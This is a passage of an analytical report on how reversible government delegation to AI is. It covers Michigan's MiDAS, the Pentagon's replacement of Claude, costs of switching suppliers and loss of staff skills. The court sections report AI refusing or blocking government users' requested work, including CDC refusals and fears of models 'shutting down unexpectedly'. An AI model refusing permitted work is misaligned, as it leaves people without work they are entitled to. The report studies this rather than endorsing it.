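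The researchers could find only cancellations that had left a public trace, so they would probably have missed an agency that quietly let a licence expire. They also did not know how many systems were still running, so the 61 cancellations cannot be turned into a failure rate. They did not set out to compare how much agencies spent on going back or how many staff they had to hire.

### Michigan's fraud detector

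Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency cut many of its staff before the state discovered that the agency's new automated system was making errors. The agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which had cost about $47 million, in October 2013. Around the same time, it cut roughly a third of its workforce. MiDAS may not have been the only reason for the cuts, because unemployment was falling and federal funding was falling with it.

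MiDAS handled the agency's claims and payments, and checked for fraud by comparing what claimants had reported with their employers' quarterly wage records. Sometimes it spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. A worker who earned $6,000 in January and February, lost her job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have earned about $460 every week of the quarter, including the weeks when she truthfully reported earning nothing.

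The system then sent her an online questionnaire. MiDAS could issue a fraud finding against people who did not reply within ten days, and many had stopped checking their accounts because they no longer claimed benefits. The state demanded repayment of the benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount, plus interest. Somebody who had received $1,000 could owe more than $5,000. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people went bankrupt.

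In August 2015, after claimants and a union sued, the agency stopped letting the computer find fraud by itself. Staff began reviewing the old cases, and in their first review they reversed 93% of 22,427 decisions that MiDAS had made alone. By August 2017 they had examined all the fraud findings from the period.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
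| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total the agency had wrongly accused about 44,000 people, or 70% of those it found guilty. Employees took part in the cases in the second row and were still wrong almost half the time, so an official's approval was not enough to make the automated system safe. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but an employee who starts with the computer's accusation and the same wage records can easily repeat its mistake.

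### What it took to bring people back

Michigan gave only the fraud decision back to people. MiDAS kept processing claims and payments, so the agency did not have to rebuild the whole office it had shrunk. A state law passed in December 2017 forbids fraud findings based only on a discrepancy identified by a computer and requires an employee to examine the facts independently.

Reviewing the old decisions in all 62,784 cases would have taken about 75 full-time employees a year, assuming two hours per case (an invented figure). The agency had to do this with a third fewer staff while new claims kept arriving.

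Michigan had refunded about $21 million by 2017. A separate class action went on much longer because the state argued that people could not sue it for damages over this kind of violation. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in July 2022, and that October Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle. Together, the refunds and settlement nearly equaled the cost of building MiDAS, not counting the review, legal fees and uncompensated losses.

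Australia made a similar error on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income over fortnights. The government conceded in 2019 that this was unlawful, and in 2020 promised to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. In both places, switching off the faulty calculation was quick, but finding and repaying the people it had harmed took years.

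### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon removed Anthropic's model, Claude, because the two sides disagreed over who should decide what the military could do with it, not because of doubts about whether it worked.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a person's decision.

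That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the Pentagon held that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. The Pentagon also objected on principle, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the military would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

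On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

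Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, though departments like the Pentagon had six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation the same day. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the military's classified networks. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms and then, after criticism, added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

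### Seven months to remove Claude

Some civilian agencies stopped using Anthropic's models almost immediately. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. A California judge later suspended the wider government ban (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026), but the appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk stand while it considered the case.

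The Pentagon could not move as fast. In early March, Claude was the only commercial AI model on its classified systems, and the military was using it in the war with Iran, mainly to search and summarise intelligence reports. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove it within 180 days. The court dates her memo to 5 March, while CBS News gives 6 March. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), she allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", where a unit had no workable alternative for a critical task.

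On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran to other models (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Hegseth's original six-month deadline was 27 August, and Davies's 180-day deadline was 2 September. On 2 April Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May.

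Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Software firms buy from one another, so a company may run a program for years without knowing whose AI model it uses. In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find and report every use by 1 August, and then to remove them all within a month. Replacing a model may be simple once an engineer knows where it is used, but an organisation that has kept no record of where it uses AI models must first compile one.

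On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as calling the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of the dispute. On 11 October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced".

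### When did Claude leave Maven?

Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, software that helps the military combine intelligence and plan strikes. Claude was part of it, but public statements don't make clear when it was removed. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Sankar's remark in October gave no date, so it could refer to a recent change or one finished long before.

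Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems. If those tests covered Maven, and if "months ago" meant at least two months, Claude left Maven between early June and early July. But Maven could have stopped using Claude earlier while tests continued on other systems. Michael also had reason to make the change sound quick, because he was responsible for it.

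How to judge the move depends on when it was completed. A change completed by June would have taken about three months during a war. If it was completed in late September, it would have taken seven months, nearly all the time the Pentagon had allowed itself.

### Two court rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits in March, because the government had used two laws against it. It won one case and lost the other.

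On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing before acting. The judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, but she objected to the wider penalties, which included a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even on work for civilian customers.

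She also found little evidence of danger. In a four-page justification, the Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael had written to Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here".

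The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority was concerned that the limits Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

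The majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. It also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

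The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law refers to "any person" and adds those who "otherwise manipulate" it, which makes it easier to apply to an American supplier with its own rules. But the judges also read similar events differently. Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in one case in 2025, which the California ruling describes as a problem with the ordinary commercial version that Anthropic promptly helped to fix. The ruling also notes that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the overseas operation.

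Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026) thinks the full appeals court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can decline to buy Claude.

### Did the change affect military operations?

Sankar said that replacing Claude at the Pentagon had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He knows the system well, but he also has a commercial interest in describing the change as smooth. Palantir sells Maven, and he said in the same interview that customers' ability to switch models was driving the company's commercial growth.

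Some of the known facts support him. Maven lets application developers choose among models, so Palantir could replace Claude without replacing the software around it. Claude was used mainly for reading and summarising, which several companies' models do well. Michael said that military users of Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. But he too was defending his own decision, and neither man offered measurements.

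A fair test would compare how often staff missed important reports or misidentified targets, and how long the work took, before and after the change. Without such figures, "no operational impact" may mean only that the work continued. Staff who rely on a model's summaries might never see the reports left out of them.

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could achieve as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that the replacements are worse.

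The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Sankar also mentioned open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, but the Pentagon's staff still reach these through Palantir's software. The Pentagon no longer depends on Anthropic, but it is no less dependent on Palantir or on AI than before.

### Planning a thousand strikes without AI

Sankar also gave figures that suggest how much labor returning the work to people would take. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI.

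A plan that takes 50 people 14 days requires 700 person-days of work, so the Pentagon would need about 700 planners working every day to produce one daily without AI. The campaign in Iran ran at close to that pace. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day there and striking most of them.

These figures are probably oversimplified. Sankar did not explain whether the four hours include collecting the intelligence, checking the targets and getting legal approval. Some of the time saved may also come from ordinary databases and maps, which the planners would keep if they lost the AI. But even if only a tenth of the 700 people were needed, that would still be 70 trained people with security clearances doing what one person does now.

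The Pentagon could instead accept a slower campaign, in which the original 50 planners would prepare about 70 strikes a day and have more time to examine each target. But a military that has built its operations around 1,000 targets a day would have to change much more than its planning office.

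## Will delegation to AI be easier or harder to reverse than outsourcing?

The Pentagon took at most seven months to replace Claude, while HMRC was still extending its contract with Capgemini seven years after it first negotiated to take work back. But the Pentagon only changed AI supplier. It might have needed hundreds of extra planners to plan strikes at the same pace without AI.

Other governments will probably find the same. Changing supplier should be easier with AI than with outsourcing, but returning the work to people should be much harder. Governments also have a fairly good chance of taking control in-house, at least if they can hire engineers.

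| Factor | Effect on reversal, compared with outsourcing | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several competing models | Easier to change supplier | Moderate, mostly from the Pentagon |
| Falling prices | Easier to change supplier or run a model in-house | Strong on prices, weak on reversal |
| Open-weight models | Easier to take control in-house | Moderate; little public experience so far |
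| AI that explains and rewrites software | Easier to take control in-house | Moderate for explaining code, weak for whole systems |
| Introductory prices | Harder to foresee the cost of staying | Weak, because the offers are recent |
| Sudden withdrawal of a model | Less time to prepare | Strong that it can happen, weak on how often |
| No supplier's staff to hire | Harder to return work to people | Strong |
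| Growing workloads | Harder to return work to people | Weak, mostly one company's figures |
| Fewer entry-level posts | Harder to return work to people | Weak for government |
| Loss of skill through using AI | Harder to return work to people | Moderate for short-term loss, almost none for lasting loss |

### Is automation a kind of outsourcing?

Dickinson and Yates (2021), two public service researchers in Australia, describe AI-supported automation as "technological outsourcing". There was little solid evidence on how such automation affects public agencies, so they used research on outsourcing to help agencies decide which processes to automate. The comparison works well for hollowing out, because a benefits office stops practising the work whether a contractor or a machine processes its claims, and it still has to answer for the results.

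The comparison with outsourcing works less well for bargaining. A contractor has its own interests and can use its knowledge of the work to get a higher price. An AI model does not negotiate, but the company that sells it does, and could still use a government's dependence to charge more. With AI, though, the two sides need each other less. Capgemini and its subcontractors had thousands of people working on HMRC's systems and would have lost a great deal if HMRC had left suddenly. An AI developer sells the same model to many customers, which makes it easier for a government to leave but also for the developer to refuse a government's terms, as Anthropic did with a contract worth up to $200 million.

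AI differs most from a contractor in that it can be copied. Nobody can duplicate a contractor's 200 caseworkers, so an office that changes contractor has to move live work from one team to another. With AI, the office can run two models on the same claims and compare the results. If it decides 100,000 claims a year and a model costs 50p per claim (an invented figure), running a second model for a year would cost £50,000. In the earlier example, three months of double running with the human contractor cost £3 million. Officials would still have to examine the claims on which the models disagreed.

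Copying also multiplies mistakes. Some of two hundred caseworkers will read a new rule correctly and the rest will misread it in different ways, but a single model may make the same mistake in every claim and leave the office with thousands of people to repay.

### Are AI models interchangeable?

The case for easy reversal rests on models being interchangeable. Several companies sell models with similar abilities that all take instructions in ordinary language. If one company raises its price or imposes unwelcome terms, its customers can move to another. On this view, AI has little of the asset specificity that tied HMRC to Capgemini.

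The Pentagon's experience supports this, but few customers have as much bargaining power, and nobody has published measurements of how well the replacements performed. Models also respond differently to the same instructions, so an office that has spent two years refining its instructions and tests for one model would have to redo some of that work to switch to another.

Agencies can also have trouble finding where they use a model. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, point out that Claude is part of products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that federal agencies use widely. This is a serious problem, and the Air Force had to ask its contractors to search for hidden uses. Goodwin and Salem also note that agencies cannot reliably identify software written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That matters less for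 reversal, because a program Claude wrote will keep working after the agency stops using Claude.

Even if models were perfectly interchangeable, this would only make it easier for a government to change supplier, not to work without AI. A household can switch electricity company in a few weeks, but it can't easily do without electricity. Competition between AI companies protects a government from any one of them, but it may increase dependence on AI, because officials will delegate more readily when they know they can change supplier.

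### Low prices now, higher prices later?

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. This helps a government that wants to leave a supplier, because it can usually buy last year's abilities more cheaply from another one. Its total bill may still rise if it moves to newer models or uses AI for more tasks.

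AI companies have also offered governments prices far below the commercial rate. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, announced deals under a programme called OneGov. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models for $1, Google charged 47 cents per agency and xAI 42 cents. The offers were temporary, mostly lasting between a year and 18 months. Robles (2026) reports in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* that by August 2026 the GSA had agreed to extend some of them.

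The offers resemble the outsourcing contracts that lost money for the supplier at first and made it back later, though the suppliers may just want to show agencies what their products can do. An agency that pays $1 doesn't learn whether the AI is worth its normal price. If it cuts staff during the offer, it will have to pay that price or hire people again once the offer ends.

Competition limits how far one supplier can then raise its price, especially if the office can switch to a rival cheaply. But it does not protect the office if all the suppliers end their discounts at about the same time. The offers are so recent that there is not yet much evidence of what agencies will do when those offers expire.

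### When a model disappears overnight

A government can lose access to an AI model without notice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company disabled both late that evening. According to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, the order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic therefore shut out all its customers, including Americans.

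The US government worried that users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5 and use it for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the order was the first known time the US had used export controls this way. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

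Older Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available throughout. An agency that had already tested its work on one of them could have carried on with little disruption, but any other agency would have had to choose between using an untested model and stopping work for 18 days.

Contractors can fail suddenly too, as Carillion did, but their employees still know how to do the job. Another firm can take them on, as one did with the staff of the probation company Working Links. When a developer withdraws a model, there are no such employees to take on. The June order also showed governments outside the United States that a foreign government could decide to withdraw a model.

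### Running the model in-house

An open-weight model removes this risk because a government can keep its own copy, which the developer can't switch off or charge more for later. A benefits office could download such a model today, whereas the Post Office decided in 2012 to leave Fujitsu and did not get a licence to the Horizon code until 2023.

When a government owns a copy of an open-weight model, the developer's training choices still affect what the model will and won't do, although engineers can change some of this with further training. Open-weight models have also usually been less capable than the best commercial ones, and many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, whose models some governments will not use for sensitive work.

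The greater danger is that lock-in moves from the model to the software around it. To decide housing claims, the office also needs connections to the payment system, instructions that reflect the law, and thousands of test cases with known answers. These are worth little to anyone else. If a supplier owns them, the office can replace the model and still depend on the supplier.

AI itself may help here, since models can already explain old code well and are getting better at translating it. They could also compare a supplier's documents with what its software does, or interview departing staff and organise their answers. That should lower the cost of taking over a system, and governments did not have this help when they left earlier IT contracts. There is much less evidence that AI can recover the reasons behind a rule when nobody wrote them down.

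### Returning the work to people

When a government takes a service back from a contractor, it can usually hire the people who have been doing the work. More than 7,000 probation staff returned to the public service this way. Goodwin and Salem describe AI as a second wave of privatisation, in which privately developed systems replace both public workers and the private workers who took over public jobs in the first wave. After that second wave, a benefits office that wants to take its work back has no contractor's staff to hire.

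If the office has kept ten experienced caseworkers, and each can train two recruits a year, it will have 30 people after one year, 90 after two and 270 after three. So even if nobody leaves and every recruit can teach after a year, it needs between two and three years to reach 200. A contractor's team could have transferred to the office in a day. The office might reach 200 sooner by hiring former caseworkers, but fewer will be available each year.

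Workloads may also grow until people can no longer handle them. Suppose the 200 caseworkers each decided 500 claims a year, 100,000 in total. With AI, the office could reassess every claim monthly and catch changes in income much sooner. That would be 1.2 million decisions a year, enough to occupy 2,400 caseworkers if each reassessment took as long as the original decision. The office could return to yearly decisions unless Parliament had by then required monthly ones by law. Claimants can use AI too, and if it helps them submit more claims and appeals, the office won't be able to return to its old workload. The Pentagon's targeting figures are the clearest example of such growth so far, but they come from a company that sells the software.

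The supply of future experts may also shrink. An essay in Social Europe, an online political magazine, argues that institutions will cut junior posts first because AI can most easily match what junior staff produce. Those posts are also where people learn to judge difficult cases.

Data from the private sector give this argument some support. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The study can't rule out other causes, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology. Governments also recruit differently, and often cut entry-level hiring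 for budgetary reasons unrelated to AI.

### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

The best-known study of skill loss, published by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some examinations without the AI after it arrived. In the three months before its introduction, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the unassisted examinations they did in the three months after, the rate was 22.4%.

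That is a large fall for such a short time, but the AI may not have caused all of it. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before it was introduced, which suggests that the workload or the patients had changed too. The study also didn't follow the doctors for a longer period without AI, so it doesn't show whether their performance would have recovered after a few weeks of practice.

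*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial on learning a new skill, as opposed to keeping an old one. The 52 participants, mostly junior programmers, had to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance.

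This is good evidence that AI reduced what people learned in that session, because the researchers assigned them to the groups at random. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which has no commercial interest in such a result. Participants who asked the AI to explain ideas scored much better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The trial covered one short session with one library, and did not test whether the gap lasted or whether experienced programmers lose what they already know.

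The trial is more relevant than the colonoscopy study to a government rebuilding a team. If an office trains its new caseworkers with AI, they could finish training faster but learn less. How much they learn would probably depend heavily on how they use the AI.

There seems to be no published study of whether public officials do worse without AI after getting used to it. In a British government trial, 20,000 civil servants estimated that an AI assistant saved them 26 minutes a day each, but the trial did not test their skills. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published a related experiment in 2023, in which 1,345 Dutch civil servants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment measured deference to advice, not loss of skill. It also took place soon after a scandal over an algorithm that had contributed to families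 being wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made officials unusually wary.

Some lost skills don't matter much. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, distinguishes ordinary deskilling, such as forgetting how to do a calculation by hand, from "capacity dissolution", in which an institution can no longer explain, challenge or refuse the work that a machine does in its name. This could happen even if the machine never made a mistake. Yao's argument is philosophical and includes no data, but it helps to identify what a government needs to keep. A benefits office may not need anyone who can add up a household's income unaided, but it does need someone who can tell a claimant why the rule applies to her, and another way to decide her claim if it turns the AI off.

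### Could delegation to AI become irreversible?

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that delegation to AI becomes harder to reverse over time because agencies come to depend on it. They use principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party hands work to another that it can't fully supervise. They reason that an agency lets its human expertise decline as it automates, and without that expertise it finds it hard to change or end the arrangement, even if the system performs badly or the public turns against it. They call this "failure by success" because the early benefits encourage the agency to delegate more.

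They then tested how the public might react, in a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, covering taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Each description was randomly assigned to show officials doing the work, AI doing it with clear benefits, or AI doing it with the same benefits plus a warning. One warning was that the government would become too dependent on AI and lose human expertise. The others were about decisions nobody could challenge and systems nobody could understand.

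Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. But it also raised people's feeling that they were losing control, from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. With the warning about dependence, that feeling rose to 5.43. Between 66% and 71% of those who read one of the three warnings wanted the state to use less AI.

The researchers told people that dependence was a risk and recorded how they felt about it, so these results measure attitudes rather than reversibility. No version of the survey had a private contractor doing the work, so it can't show whether people dislike depending on AI more than depending on a company like Capita. The results do suggest that a government might come under pressure to reverse course once the public learns how dependent it has become.

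The theoretical argument is more useful for judging reversibility, and it fits what happened to departments that outsourced their IT. But it depends on the agency losing its experts. An agency that used AI but had its caseworkers do enough of the work to keep their skills would avoid most of the problem, though it would save less.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people have influence over states, even where elections are weak, because states have always needed them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers and police. Officials can refuse orders, and citizens can withhold their cooperation. If AI comes to do most of this work and generate most of the tax revenue, people lose that influence. The paper argues that this could happen gradually, that governments that insist on using people will fall behind those that don't, and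 that the result could be effectively permanent.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the outsourcing cases are a poor guide to the long run. They describe a future in which nobody who could reverse delegation to AI has a reason to do so. In each outsourcing case, a government wanted the work back, and voters, courts or auditors could press it to act.

Their evidence is mostly historical analogy. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and so can ignore them. Researchers dispute even that example. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil wealth to make them more authoritarian. The argument also requires AI to outperform people at nearly everything a state does.

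Competition is the part of the argument that matters most for reversal now, but it affects some services more than others. A military that returned to human planners could lose a war to one that still used AI. A benefits office has no foreign rival, so the pressure on it comes from its budget. Michigan's legislature could require people to examine fraud cases again, and the only disadvantage to the state would be the cost.

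### New Zealand's job cuts

New Zealand plans to cut public service jobs, partly because it expects AI to make up for them. In May 2026 the finance minister, Nicola Willis, capped the core public service at 55,000 full-time equivalent staff by July 2029. That would be 8,700 fewer than in December 2025, according to Moir, in *$2.4 billion in savings as thousands of public service jobs cut*. The National Party's *Public service to be overhauled* (2026), Willis's announcement, lists greater use of AI and other digital tools alongside fewer departments and shrinking budgets.

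The government chose 55,000 because it is about 1% of the population, which ministers consider the historical norm, and not by estimating how much work AI could do. *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026), by the national public broadcaster RNZ, examined 16 official documents and found little detailed modelling of how the cuts would work, what they would save or what more AI would cost. There may be more modelling in an important paper from 4 May, most of which the government had blanked out.

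Of the NZ$2.4 billion in savings promised over four years, NZ$424 million is available now and NZ$2 billion will come from future reductions in agencies' budgets, according to the New Zealand Treasury's Budget summary, *Public service transformation* (2026). Agencies must absorb those reductions, which make up more than four fifths of the total, whether or not AI helps them, so the promised savings are not an estimate of AI's benefits either.

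The government did have a model of digital savings, which PwC built. The Public Service Commission's *Information request regarding advice and modelling underpinning estimated digital cost savings* (2026), a response under the freedom of information law, includes some of the model's assumptions. The model grouped 46 agencies into 15 clusters that would share systems, and assumed that they could halve centralised equipment such as servers. It used anonymous answers to a 2024 survey, so the modellers did not know which agencies had replied or how much of the public service they covered. The Commission calls the model "indicative only" and warns that the released figures may not match those in the Cabinet paper. The model estimated savings from merging computer systems, including some staff savings, so it isn't evidence that AI could do the work of 8,700 people.

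Officials warned ministers that a limit of 55,000 could worsen existing risks to performance, and suggested allowing two more years. They also pointed out that many back-office staff support frontline services indirectly, and that losing them could slow the adoption of new technology. The public service commissioner, Brian Roche, supported the faster timetable. He accepted that it would require "a higher risk tolerance", but wanted the limit low enough that "the full impact and value of AI is captured".

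Roche's argument has some merit, since an agency with plenty of staff has little reason to change how it works. But New Zealand is setting staff numbers before testing the technology, as Canada did with Phoenix. It is moving more slowly than Canada did, and Willis expects many of the reductions to come from people leaving voluntarily. That avoids a sudden loss of experience, but the people who leave won't necessarily be the ones whose work AI can do.

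The cuts could also lead to more outsourcing. According to Cabinet papers cited in *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts* (Tilo, 2026), AI's gains could be slow to arrive, and a tight limit might push agencies towards contractors and consultants. New Zealand would then have fewer public servants and more suppliers, as happened in Britain when contractors did not count towards the headcount. The same papers suggest that agencies may have to cut more than 11,000 existing jobs, because they also have to offset about 2,400 new ones.

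In *The push for a smaller public service* (2026), New Zealand academics Allen, Boston and Macaulay say they think it far from certain that fewer staff and more AI will give better value. A press release from the Public Service Association, a union, goes further. *PSA says Greens public service announcement necessary to start rebuild* (2026) blames earlier job cuts at the social development ministry for errors that wrongly reduced the benefits of 14,450 people. The union is campaigning against the cuts, and the release offers no evidence that separates their effect from other causes.

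The government may also be cutting the people it would need to supervise AI or replace a supplier. In November the Public Service Commission proposed reducing the permanent posts in the Government Digital Delivery Agency from 158 to 113, although 24 of the 158 were already vacant. News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third* (2026), which relies on figures from the same union, reports that the agency was seven months old. Under the proposal, the agency would stop delivering digital services itself and advise other agencies instead.

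Australia, by contrast, has committed A$166.4 million over three years to expanding its own AI platform and piloting an assistant for public servants, according to the Australian Department of Finance (2026). In a separate briefing, the department wrote that the government "has no intention of using AI to remove jobs". A later government could change its mind, but if Australia switched the assistant off next year, it would still have the staff who used to work without it.

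For now, New Zealand's plan is also easy to reverse. The core public service had 63,912 full-time equivalent staff at the end of June 2026, about as many as in December. The general election was on 7 November, and the Commission has said the next government will decide whether to keep the target. If it drops the target soon, it mainly gives up savings that agencies have not yet made. A government that changed its mind in 2029 would have to recruit and train thousands of people.

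## What would keep delegation to AI reversible, and at what price?

New Zealand can still drop its plan cheaply because most of the staff are still in their jobs. A government that goes ahead with automation can pay to keep some of its ability to go back, but no single safeguard covers all three degrees of reversal. A copy of its data will help a benefits office move to another AI company, but it won't help the office decide claims by hand if its caseworkers have gone.

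| Degree of reversal | Safeguards | Yearly cost for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Changing supplier | Portable data and prompts, a test set the office owns, a second model in use | Under £0.1m |
| Taking control in-house | Rights to fine-tuned models, an open-weight model, computers and engineers to run it | About £0.5m |
| Returning work to people | Staff who still decide some cases, written procedures, rehearsals without the AI | About £1m |

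The costs are rough estimates for the invented office, which decides 100,000 claims a year and used to need 200 caseworkers.

### Keeping the option to change supplier

Prompts are the instructions that tell a model how to read a tenancy agreement or when to refer a claim to an official. If they exist only inside the supplier's product, the office will have to write them again when it leaves. The office should also try loading its exported data into another system once a year, because an export can contain every record but not the links between claimants and their payments.

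A test set is a collection of past claims for which experienced caseworkers have agreed the right answers. With 2,000 claims, the office could measure an error rate of 2% to within about 0.6 percentage points. If a caseworker decides 500 claims a year and costs £50,000, the set would cost £200,000 to create. Replacing a quarter of the claims each year to keep it up to date would cost £50,000 a year. The office should hide the test set from suppliers, who could otherwise tune a model to pass it.

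The office could also run a second model on one claim in 20, which would cost £2,500 a year at 50p a claim. If the two models disagreed on 5% of those claims, checking the disagreements would take a caseworker half a year and cost £25,000. The Pentagon had no second model on its classified systems when it fell out with Anthropic. A second product that also ran on Claude would not have helped, so an office needs to know which model each product uses.

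### Keeping the option to run the AI in-house

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on the office's own cases, which adjusts the model's parameters. The base model usually belongs to the supplier, so an office can own the adjustments but have no right to run the fine-tuned model. The office should therefore either keep the training examples, so that it can repeat the fine-tuning on another model, or fine-tune an open-weight model from the start.

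An open-weight fallback needs servers and engineers. Two servers at £400,000 each, replaced every four years, would cost £200,000 a year, and three engineers at £100,000 each would bring the annual total to £500,000 (all invented figures). Several agencies could share the servers. Renting them from a cloud company might cost less, but the office would then depend on that company.

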